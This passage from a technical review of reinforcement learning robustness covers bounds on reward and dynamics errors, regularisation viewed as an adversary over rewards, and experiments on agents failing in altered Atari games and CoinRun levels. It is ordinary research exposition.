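$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

They construct a case that reaches this bound, which shows that no smaller bound is possible. In one environment, the agent stays forever in a state where the reward is 1 per step. In the other, it has a probability of $\epsilon_T/2$ at each step of moving to a state where the reward is 0 forever. We calculated the values in the table from these formulas, using a discount factor of 0.99 and only one type of error at a time.

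| Size of the error | Largest effect of a reward error | Largest effect of a dynamics error, original lemma | Largest effect of a dynamics error, Lobel and Parr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 495 (impossible, since values can't exceed 100) | 83.2 |

Even with the tighter bound, a dynamics error of 0.01 can lower a policy's value 33 times as much as a reward error of 0.01. To lower the value of the policy in Lobel and Parr's example by 33.1 through rewards alone, an adversary would have to subtract 0.33 from the reward at every step.

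Bad rewards can still do harm, because reward errors are often much larger than 0.01. A sensor that always reports 0 instead of 1 has an error of 1, which gives a bound of 100. The bound also isn't an estimate of the typical loss. In the lemma, perfectly correcting the rewards reduces $\epsilon_R$ to zero but leaves $\epsilon_T$ unchanged.

The lemma compares the same policy in two environments, but a trainer usually wants to know how far a policy learned in training falls short of the best policy for deployment. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice their bound, or about 66 when the dynamics error is 0.01.

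### When the policy still works

Some changes don't affect which policy is best. If the ramp becomes slightly slippery and the success rate falls to 94%, the ramp is worth 6.4 and is still the better route. Even a large change may not matter if it affects all the options in the same way or only affects places where the agent never goes. The argument therefore shows only that a policy can fail, and experiments are needed to find out how often and how badly.

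An agent that keeps learning after deployment can also adapt. By our calculation, a robot that starts a fresh estimate on the wet ramp needs about 320 trips before its average reward is likely to be at least two standard errors below 6. Its total reward over those trips is about 650 lower than if it had taken the long route from the start. A robot that gives equal weight to all its past trips adapts much more slowly. After a million trips on the dry ramp, it needs another half a million on the wet ramp before its overall average falls below 6.

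Eysenbach and colleagues also tested agents that kept learning in deployment after learning in the training environment. On two of the four tasks, these agents did about as well as those trained with DARC. Reward correction can still help such agents, unless the new environment also changes the sensor's error rates.

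## Can worst-case rewards stand in for changed dynamics?

A trainer who doesn't know how slippery the ramp will be can't work out the right penalty for tipping over. The trainer could instead prepare the agent for the worst rewards an adversary might choose, hoping that some of them have the same effect as a wet ramp. A common training technique already does this without an actual adversary.

### How a penalty acts as an adversary

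Policy regularisation adds to the objective a term that penalises a policy for being deterministic or for moving far from a reference policy. Trainers mostly use it to keep an agent exploring. The SAC algorithm, for example, includes such a term to encourage varied actions.

A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$$

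The penalty $D$ is zero when the agent's policy matches the reference policy. If the reference policy picks all actions equally often, the penalty grows as the agent concentrates on fewer actions. The agent maximises its average reward minus $\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that an agent trained with such a penalty behaves as if an adversary were choosing its rewards. The penalty is a convex function of the action probabilities, which means its graph curves upwards like a bowl. At any point, the height of such a graph equals the height of the highest plane that never rises above the graph. Each plane gives every action a fixed number, averages these numbers according to the action probabilities, and adds a constant. An agent's average reward is calculated with the same averaging,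 so the numbers act as fixed changes to the reward for each action. Subtracting the penalty is therefore the same as letting an adversary choose the plane that lowers the agent's score the most, and subtracting both its reward changes and its constant.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the price into a limit. With a KL penalty, the adversary can subtract $\Delta r(s,a)$ from each reward as long as, in every state,

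$$\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\Delta r(s,a)/\lambda}\le 1$$

An adversary that cuts the reward for one action must raise the reward for another action in the same state. If there are two actions and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the increase must be larger than the cut, because the exponential rises more for a cut than it falls for an equal increase. For all rewards within this limit, the agent's return is at least its regularised value, which is its original average return minus the penalty.

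### An example with one state

Suppose an agent has only one state and two actions, which pay 1 and 0. (The example is our own.) The reference policy picks each action half the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, so it picks the first action

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+1}=88.1\%$$

of the time. Its average reward is 0.881 and its penalty is 0.164, which gives a regularised value of 0.717.

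The worst-case adversary lowers the first reward by 0.283 and raises the second by 0.717, so both actions give a reward of 0.717. These changes are exactly at the adversary's limit, because $0.5e^{0.566}+0.5e^{-1.434}=1$. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary generally makes an agent indifferent between the actions it uses. Husain and colleagues prove that the agent's policy is optimal for the adversary's rewards, but in this example every other policy is too.

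Mixing the actions protects the agent from an adversary that reacts to its policy. If the agent always picked the first action, the adversary could raise the second reward enormously without helping the agent and cut the first by almost 0.347, leaving the agent with about 0.653.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Probability of the first action | Average reward, original rewards | Average reward, worst-case rewards |
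| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.881 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.622 | 0.562 |

A stronger penalty protects the agent against larger changes, but it also lowers both the original reward and the guaranteed minimum.

Some simple changes fall outside the adversary's limit. Suppose the first action starts to fail a fifth of the time, so its average reward drops to 0.8, while the second action's reward stays at 0. The adversary can't make this change because it can't lower one reward without raising the other. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the agent's average reward falls to 0.705, below the guaranteed 0.717. An agent trained without the penalty would always pick the first action and average 0.8, so preparing for an adversary has made the regularised agent do worse.

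### What stays fixed in the duality

Neither proof lets the adversary change the transition dynamics. Husain and colleagues consider only the patterns of states and actions that some policy can produce under the training dynamics. Under a technical condition that common penalties meet, they show that the adversary's rewards have the form

$$r'(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $V$ gives each state a number. The training probabilities $T$ appear in the formula itself, so the adversary has to take them as given.

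Brekelmans and colleagues write that regularised policies generalise to new environments, by which they mean environments with new rewards. In their grid world, an agent receives 5 for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. The imagined adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill from the square beside it, and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A strong regularisation penalty prepares the agent for larger changes of this kind, but the water never moves and a step to the right always has the same effect.

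### Maximum entropy and changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, argue that regularisation does protect against some changes in dynamics. They study maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus for the entropy of its policy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are:

$$\mathcal H_\pi=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

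With a uniform reference policy, the KL penalty equals a constant minus this entropy, so the two methods produce the same policy.

The protection applies to the original reward $r$, but the agent has to train on a more pessimistic one. For attempts of $n$ steps and rewards that are always positive, the pessimistic reward is

$$\bar r=\tfrac1n\log r+\mathcal H_T$$

where $\mathcal H_T$ is the entropy of the next state under the training dynamics. The logarithm makes the agent cautious, because it weighs the loss of most of a reward heavily. The entropy term draws the agent to places where the outcome is already unpredictable, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. A trainer needs a good model of the dynamics to calculate this term, unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere. In that case the term is a constant and the trainer can drop it.

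Let $J$ be the agent's total pessimistic reward in training plus its total entropy bonus, both on average. According to the theorem, the worst-case return in the original reward is at least

$$n\,e^{J}$$

for every changed environment with dynamics $\tilde T$ that satisfy

$$\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{T(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde T(s'|s_t,a)}\le\epsilon$$

on average over the states $s_t$ that the agent visits in training. The ratio is large when a transition that was common in training becomes rare. Since $\epsilon$ limits only an average, the adversary can change the dynamics greatly in a few states or slightly in many.

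This set can include outcomes that never occurred in training. If a robot never falls off a dry ledge but has a 20% chance of falling at each step on a wet one, the probability of staying on the ledge drops from 1 to 0.8, a ratio of only 1.25. Because all rewards are positive, a fall can at worst deprive the robot of all later reward, so the guarantee can cover falls that the robot has never experienced. However, the set may exclude a constant sideways push. In Eysenbach and Levine's worked example, where the dynamics have normally distributed noise, it does so unless the changed environment is also noisier.

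The proof takes logarithms, which turns a change in dynamics into an extra reward of $\log\tilde T-\log T$. DARC's correction is the same expression, but here an adversary picks the deployment dynamics. The rest of the proof follows from the result about adversarial rewards.

As printed, the inequality gives a lower bound that can exceed the actual return. Suppose there is one state with two actions that both always give a reward of 1, and an attempt lasts ten steps. The return is 10 whatever the agent does. The pessimistic reward is zero, and an agent that picks actions at random has an entropy of $\log 2$ per step, so the bound is $10\times2^{10}$, or 10,240.

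The error seems to arise where the proof replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty and leaves out the size of the limit. By our calculation, the bound should be

$$n\,e^{J-\epsilon}$$

In the example, $\epsilon$ must be at least $10\log2$ to cover even the unchanged environment, and at that value the corrected bound is exactly 10. The main claim still holds, because for any fixed $\epsilon$ the policy with the highest $J$ also has the highest bound. But Eysenbach and Levine recommend more entropy as a way to cover more environments, and under the corrected formula a larger $\epsilon$ also weakens the guarantee.

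### What the maximum-entropy experiments found

In one of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and an obstacle appeared only after training. An agent trained with almost no entropy bonus always pushed the puck along the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle. An agent trained with a larger bonus had learned many routes and often got the puck past the obstacle.

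Another robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm moved the hole to the worst nearby position. Both kinds of agent succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and at larger distances neither did. On standard tasks in which the robot's mass changed after training, maximum-entropy learning with a large entropy bonus did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness.

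When something knocked the puck aside after 20 steps, only the agent with the largest bonus coped with the bigger displacements. Adding random noise to a standard policy was less effective. In a navigation task, the noise got the agent around a new obstacle but also drove it into high-cost areas. The maximum-entropy agent kept its actions predictable near those areas and varied them elsewhere.

The agents trained in a single environment, and all but one of the tests then changed that environment. In the exception, a button-pressing task, Eysenbach and Levine shifted the button's apparent position in the robot's observations instead of moving the button. So the experiments are good evidence that regularisation can help with some changes, but weaker evidence for the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine don't mention using the pessimistic reward in these tests, and the agents seem to have trained on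 the ordinary reward. An entropy bonus also makes an agent explore more, so part of the benefit may come from seeing more of the training environment.

In the one-state example, an agent that keeps several routes in use loses little reward if the routes are almost equally good. If the second action gave a reward of 0.9 instead of 0, the agent with $\lambda=0.5$ would pick the first action 55% of the time and lose only 0.045 on average. If an obstacle then reduced the first reward to 0, the agent would still average 0.405, while an agent that always picked the first action would get nothing. This protection depends on a second route that the obstacle leaves open. If the whole floor becomes slippery, every route may fail at once.

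### The dispute over entropy and rewards

Brekelmans and colleagues object to a different part of Eysenbach and Levine's paper, its account of adversarial rewards. Eysenbach and Levine use entropy without a reference policy, so the limit on the adversary contains a plain sum instead of an average:

$$\sum_a e^{\Delta r(s,a)/\lambda}\le1$$

The adversary can only raise rewards, because if it cut one, that action alone would contribute more than 1 to the sum. In the one-state example, it would raise both rewards to 1.063, which is more than either action's original reward. The original rewards are not in the set, because leaving both unchanged gives a sum of 2.

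Eysenbach and Levine conclude from this limit, in their appendix, that a stronger entropy bonus makes a policy robust to fewer rewards. With a plain sum, a larger $\lambda$ forces the adversary to raise rewards further, so fewer sets of rewards qualify. Brekelmans and colleagues instead use the average over the reference policy, which reverses the conclusion because a larger $\lambda$ then lets the adversary make bigger cuts, as in the table above.

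Both descriptions fit the same policy, and each guarantee is correct for its own set of rewards. With $\lambda=0.5$, one gives a lower bound of 1.063 when rewards have risen enough, and the other gives a lower bound of 0.717 when some have risen and others have fallen. The second is more useful to a trainer, who worries mainly about rewards that turn out lower than expected. The dispute doesn't affect the experiments with obstacles and moved holes. But the plain sum also appears in the theorem about dynamics, which is why the unchanged environment already used up $\log2$ of $\epsilon$ per step in the ten-step example.

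### Why uncertain dynamics need a second penalty

For a single fixed policy, a change in rewards can reproduce a change in dynamics perfectly. Let $\tilde V$ be the policy's values in the changed environment. Rearranging the Bellman equation shows that the policy would have the same values under the training dynamics if each reward were

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\tilde T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,a)\big]\tilde V(s')$$

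The second term is the reward change that has the same effect as the new dynamics, and it depends on the values of the next states. Suppose the new dynamics move 1% of the probability from a good state to one with a value of 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the good state has a value of 10, the equivalent cut in the reward is 0.099. If it has a value of 100, the cut is 0.99. These values change with the policy, so the equivalent reward change does too.

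Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, make this dependence precise for worst-case changes. (MDP stands for Markov decision process.) They first suppose that only the rewards are uncertain. If the list of rewards in a state can move by a straight-line distance of at most $\alpha_r$, the worst case subtracts

$$\alpha_r\,\|\pi_s\|$$

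from the value at each step, where $\|\pi_s\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. This is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for an even mix of two actions. The penalty depends on the policy alone.

If the transition probabilities can also move by a distance of at most $\alpha_T$, the penalty becomes

$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_T\,\|v\|\big)$$

where $\|v\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of all states. The penalty now regularises both the policy and the values, hence "twice regularised".

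A method that perturbs only rewards, within preset limits, supplies the first term but not the second. To supply the second, it would have to scale the perturbations with the values while the agent learns, and the trainer would have to decide how far the dynamics might change. Noise models for faulty sensors contain no information about $\alpha_T$. A fixed reward penalty could be large enough in one problem but would be too small in another with longer attempts or higher values.

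The formula can also overstate the harm from changed dynamics. Suppose an agent with a deterministic policy earns 0.5 per step in each of 100 states, with a discount factor of 0.99. Every state has a value of 50, so no change in dynamics could hurt the agent. Yet with $\alpha_T=0.001$ and no uncertainty about rewards, the formula cuts the value of every state to about 25, by our calculation. This happens because the uncertainty set doesn't require the altered probabilities to add up to 1, so it includes dynamics in which the agent sometimes moves to no state at all.

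The proof for Derman and colleagues' planning algorithm restricts $\alpha_T$ in two further ways. First, $\alpha_T$ must be less than about $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{S})$, where $S$ is the number of states. This limit is 0.00101 in the example above. Second, $\alpha_T$ must be below a quantity whose interpretation Derman and colleagues call unclear. By our calculation, this quantity is the smallest probability of any next state under any action, so if even one next state is impossible in training, the permitted $\alpha_T$ is zero. The proof therefore doesn't cover a robot that can't slip in training but might slip afterwards, though the algorithm may still work in that case.

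The main practical advantage is speed. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues' method calculated a policy's worst-case values in 0.02 seconds, while a method that searches for the worst case at every step took 54.8 seconds to produce the same values. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with their method and roughly 100 seconds or more with the other. These tests measured computing time, so they don't show how well the policies perform in a changed environment.

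Derman and colleagues also note that Husain and colleagues' earlier results deal only with rewards, and that Eysenbach and Levine's link between entropy and uncertain dynamics is weak and limited to particular uncertainty sets.

### How far the substitution goes

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that entropy regularisation cannot solve any robust problem with uncertain transition dynamics, whether the bonus applies to the policy, to the distribution of states the agent visits, or to both. This doesn't contradict Eysenbach and Levine, who prove only a lower bound on the worst-case return. A policy that maximises a lower bound may do reasonably well in the worst case, but another policy may do better.

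The same paper also shows that a bonus for visiting a wide range of states exactly solves a problem with adversarial rewards and gives a useful lower bound on performance when the dynamics are uncertain. This bonus protects against an adversary with information about the whole environment, whereas a bonus for varied actions protects against one with only local information. The state bonus encourages the agent to spread its visits across several good paths, the kind of behaviour that got the puck past the obstacle.

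The entropy bonus can also mislead an agent. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that it can lead to the wrong policy in control tasks that require precise actions. The amount of entropy that best prepares an agent for a change may therefore prevent it from learning the original task. Also, some tests of robustness under regularisation don't involve new dynamics. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) found that entropy made policies more robust in chaotic systems when noise was added to the agent's observations.

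Worst-case rewards are therefore a partial substitute for changed dynamics. They can encourage an agent to keep using alternatives, but no change to the reward can teach a robot to steer out of a skid it has never experienced.

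## How badly do agents do when their training environment is altered?

Theory shows that a policy can fail in a changed environment, but it takes experiments to measure how badly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari video games. Most of the changes should make a game easier, or make no difference to a player who understands it. The agents had trained only on the original games, with the games' own points as rewards, so noisy rewards can't explain their drop in performance.

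Each agent had trained on 200 million frames. Blüml and colleagues ran 30 test games per version, spread over three random seeds, and report the interquartile mean. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few unusually good or bad games don't distort it.

### Losing at easier games

The table shows two of the games in detail. C51, M-DQN and i-DQN are variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), and IMPALA is an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

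| Player | Pong, original | Pong, opponent freezes | Freeway, original | Freeway, cars stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 32 | 0 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 34 | 0.4 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 33 | 0 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 7.6 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 |
| Human novices | −15.2 | −12.2 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| Random actions | −20.6 | −20.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, up to 21. In the altered version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back. Although the ball moves as before and the opponent is no stronger, five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily.

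The agents had probably learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The original opponent keeps moving its paddle toward the height of the ball, so an agent can return the ball by following that paddle until it stops moving. This mistake is hard to spot because, as Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) point out in *HackAtari*, maps of which parts of the image influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes it look as though the agent has understood the game.

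In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road, and a collision sends it back and stuns it for a few seconds. With all the cars stopped, people doubled their score, while three of the agents never got across. Blüml and colleagues don't explain these failures, but the agents may have learned to wait for traffic to move past, which stationary cars never do. But in another variant called "stop all cars edge", presumably with the cars parked at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39 and M-DQN 40, both better than on the original.

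To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues measure how much of its advantage over random play an agent loses. If $M$ and $R$ are the scores of the agent and of random play in the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ are their scores in the variant, the change is

$$\frac{(M'-R')-(M-R)}{|M-R|}$$

By our calculation from the table, PPO lost 85% of its advantage in Pong and IMPALA lost 10%, while the human players gained 55%.

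Other variants changed only what the agent saw. In Boxing, all six agents scored between 77 and 99 on the original, but between −1 and −7 when the player's character was red. In Breakout, PPO scored 391 on the original and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. Changing the layout also lowered scores. PPO's score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 7,225 to between 326 and 357 in three other mazes. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, although PPO lost much less.

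All the agents had trained with some randomness in the dynamics. A quarter of the time, the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This randomness evidently did little to prepare them for a frozen opponent or a new maze.

### How far to trust the human comparison

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variant each. (The paper gives three different totals for the participants: 128, 134 and 160.) Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

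These results support the claim that most of the variants are no harder than the originals. They are weaker evidence that people adapt instantly, because people could learn during their 15 minutes on the variant, whereas the agents' policies were fixed. People also played the variant last, when they had the most practice.

The novices also had less room to get worse. They lost the original Pong by about 15 points, which is roughly the level most of the agents fell to on the variant. The novices did about as well on the variant as on the original, or slightly better.

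Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variants for the human study partly because most agents did worse on them. Results across all 32 variants were more mixed, and PPO's raw score rose in six. The experiment shows that large failures are common after small changes, but the 15 selected variants can't show how often a randomly chosen change would cause one.

### Which agents held up

IMPALA did best among the agents that learned from the screen image. Its average score over all the variants stayed above the level of professional game testers, but it lost more than half of its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Its average stayed high because it was far better than the testers at some of the original games. In Space Invaders, it still scored 8,252 with the shields moved by three pixels, compared with a tester's score of 1,669 on the original.

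Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and its smoother updates may help, but they did not test this. The network might also matter. They state in the main text that only IMPALA used a larger, more complex network, but in the appendix they describe PPO as using an IMPALA-style one, so their comparison doesn't separate the network's effect from the algorithm's.

Another group of agents received information about objects, such as their positions, instead of the raw image. Among these, SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, had the smallest overall drop of any agent, 20%. Changes of colour had little effect on object-based agents. In the altered Pong, PPO scored 12 when it received an image with the objects separated from the background, compared with −15 when it received the full image. But most changes to gameplay still caused large losses for these agents.

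M-DQN's results are relevant to worst-case rewards because M-DQN adds an entropy term to its rewards, which is a form of policy regularisation. On the altered versions of Pong and Freeway, it did about as badly as plain DQN. This isn't a fair test of the theory, because M-DQN uses the entropy term to stabilise learning, and Blüml and colleagues tested agents with almost no random actions. Learning several ways of playing gives an agent little protection if it uses only the highest-rated one at test time. The results still show that a regularised agent can fail when an opponent's behaviour changes.

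### Whether agents can learn the altered games

An agent might score low on a variant because the variant is too hard for its algorithm. Delfosse and colleagues checked this in 2024 by training new agents on the variants.

The researchers alter the games by changing the console's memory while a game runs, because the source code is proprietary and they could not rewrite it. In Freeway, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting all ten to zero turns every car black. Pong stores the opponent's position in two cells. Overwriting one of them has no effect because the game immediately restores it, so the researchers overwrite the other whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The 2024 collection had 50 variants of 16 games, and by 2025 it had grown to more than 224 variants of more than 33 games.

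The table shows the average scores of PPO agents trained for 10 million frames, a twentieth as many as in the later study.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variant | Trained and tested on variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing, player has one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
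| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first five games, the same algorithm does well on the variant when trained on it. The algorithm can therefore learn the variant, and the agents trained on the original game did poorly because they lacked the right experience.

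Agents failed differently in the last two rows, Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, where they scored 0 even after training on the variants, although Delfosse and colleagues write that agents consistently master them. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to reach her joey and earns points on the way, such as by punching monkeys. The variant has no monkeys, so the remaining points are further away, and an agent that never reaches them gets no reward to learn from. Human players reached them and scored far more than on the original.

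In the 2025 tests, removing the enemies cut PPO's score from 13,525 to 0 in Kangaroo and from 1,836 to 0 in Seaquest. The change made the games less dangerous, but it also took away the enemies from which these agents had learned to collect points. The zeros therefore reflect two problems: the policy no longer fits the game, and rewards are hard to find. Added reward noise might help with the second problem if the agent could practise on the variant. The results for Pong and Boxing are clearer evidence of the first, because an agent can still earn as many points in those variants as before.

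### The right skill and the wrong target

Researchers had been studying how agents cope with unfamiliar game levels for several years before the Atari tests. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with as many generated levels as the trainer wants. The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and monsters, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. With enough training levels and time, agents learned a nearly optimal policy for all CoinRun levels, which would not be expected of an agent trained on only a few. Procgen, a larger set of generated games published in 2020, includes CoinRun and also varies the backgrounds and the look of the objects.

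The original CoinRun always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skill in a changed environment but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

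Di Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. The trained agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this measure would predict, so they did not ignore it completely. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A raw success rate of 59% could easily hide the problem, because an agent running to the right picks up many coins on its way.

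Di Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in just the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

### Why a cleaner reward doesn't help

Suppose $R_{\text{coin}}$ pays 1 for touching the coin and $R_{\text{end}}$ pays 1 for reaching the end of the level. With the coin always at the end, the two agree on everything that happens in training:

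$$R_{\text{coin}}(s,a,s')=R_{\text{end}}(s,a,s')$$

The agent therefore receives the same rewards whichever of the two its trainer has in mind. Something other than the reward has to determine which one the agent learns, such as how easy each is for the network to learn.

A noisy reward sensor doesn't help the agent distinguish the two targets either. If the sensor's errors depend only on the true reward, its readings have the same probabilities for both targets. Correcting the errors perfectly only recovers the true rewards, which are also the same for both. Random bonuses from the trainer don't help either, as long as the trainer chooses them without regard to where the coin is. The agent needs experience of a level where the targets are in different places.

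A noisy reward in varied levels can be more informative than a perfect one in uniform levels. As a made-up example, suppose an agent trains on 100,000 levels with a perfect sensor and the coin always at the end. It gets no evidence about whether the right target is the coin or the end of the level. Now suppose the coin is elsewhere in 1,000 of the levels, and the sensor misreads 30% of rewards. If the agent reaches the end without the coin in each of those 1,000 levels, the sensor correctly reports a reward of 0 about 700 times. The agent then has good evidence that the end isn't the target, provided it can tell those levels apart from the others.

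Agents show a similar confusion in Pong, but about which cue to follow instead of which target to pursue. In training, an agent earns the same points whether it follows the opponent's paddle or the ball, so it can't learn from the points to prefer the ball.

The 2023 paper also reports that an agent called ACE did learn to go for the coin. ACE continued to learn in the test levels but received no information about rewards there, so its extra help came from seeing the changed environment rather than from a better reward signal.

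### Agents that did better after training elsewhere

An agent trained in one environment and tested in another doesn't always score lower than an agent trained in the test environment. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, compare training in a different environment to learning tennis indoors, away from the wind, before playing outside.

They wrote their own small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and made 60 environments by changing the layouts, the behaviour of the opponents and the transition dynamics. To change the dynamics, they listed every state of a game, calculated the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and added random numbers to these probabilities. With $N$ states, a probability $p_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ becomes

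$$\frac{N\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{N+\sum_j\delta_{ij}}$$

where each $\delta_{ij}$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. The spread of this distribution is 0.1 in the low-noise version and 0.5 in the high-noise version. Moves that were impossible before, such as a sudden jump to another part of the grid, can now happen.

The formula as printed can give negative probabilities. If Bono and colleagues set these to zero, and if 0.1 and 0.5 are standard deviations, we calculate that about 4% of moves in the low-noise version and 17% in the high-noise version lead to states the original rules would not allow.

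Bono and colleagues trained one group of agents without the noise and another with it, then tested both with the noise. The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, a similar algorithm that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the scores of 500 agents.

In several versions of Pac-Man, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in it. In Pong and Breakout, the agents trained without noise did as well or better. The same thing happened when ghosts could teleport in the test version of Pac-Man but not in the training version, and, by a smaller margin, when Bono and colleagues changed how the opponent's paddle moved in Pong. They report that the differences are statistically significant, with $p<0.001$, but show their size only in graphs. In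 an appendix, they report consistent results for deep Q-networks on Pac-Man. In other environments, the agents trained with noise did better.

Bono and colleagues explain this by what the agents explored during training. They measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two groups had tried. The agents trained without noise tended to do at least as well as the others when this share was small. When it was large, the agents trained with noise tended to do better, presumably because they had practised in situations the others had never met.

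The group comparison supports this account, but the paper also reports correlations that seem to contradict it. It defines the reward gap as the score of the agents trained without noise minus the score of those trained with it. This gap should shrink as the two groups' experience diverges, so the correlation should be negative, but the printed values are +0.43 for Pac-Man and +0.26 for Pong. Bono and colleagues may have subtracted the scores in the opposite order, but the paper does not clear this up. Even a negative correlation wouldn't prove that exploration causes the effect.

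Another, simpler reason may be that a random jump can happen whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn little about how to deal with it. The best policy with jumps is therefore probably close to the best policy without them. But jumps add noise to every estimate, so an agent that trains without them can learn much the same policy from cleaner data. A wet ledge, by contrast, changes which route is best.

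The effect also depends on limited training. Q-learning with a table and a shrinking learning rate eventually finds the best policy for a fixed environment, and no agent trained elsewhere can do better in that environment. Bono and colleagues used a fixed learning rate, stopped after 1,000 episodes and drew new noise before each game, so their agents were not guaranteed to find the best policy.

These results rule out a strong version of the claim, that an agent always does best if it trains under the conditions it will face. Changed dynamics still hurt the agents that did better, since both groups scored lower with high noise than with low noise. Bono and colleagues' explanation also fits the other experiments, in which agents' performance after a change depended on whether their training had covered the situations that matter.

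### The missing experiment

All these agents learned from correct rewards, or at least from rewards that no one had added noise to. To test the claim about perturbed rewards directly, someone would have to train agents on them and then change the agents' environment.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks, mostly for simulated robots, in which an experimenter can disturb each part of the agent's interaction with its environment. One module falsifies the agent's observations and its observed rewards, another alters its actions, and a third changes the environment, for example by lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5, reshaping its legs, or changing the wind or the friction of the ground. Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. Gu and colleagues complain that researchers usually design a method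 for one kind of disturbance and evaluate it in their own environment, which makes it hard to learn how well the method works under other kinds.

None of the studies described so far trains agents on noisy or falsified rewards and then tests them under new dynamics. The closest ones test either DARC, which calculates its reward changes from experience in the deployment environment, or Eysenbach and Levine's entropy bonus.

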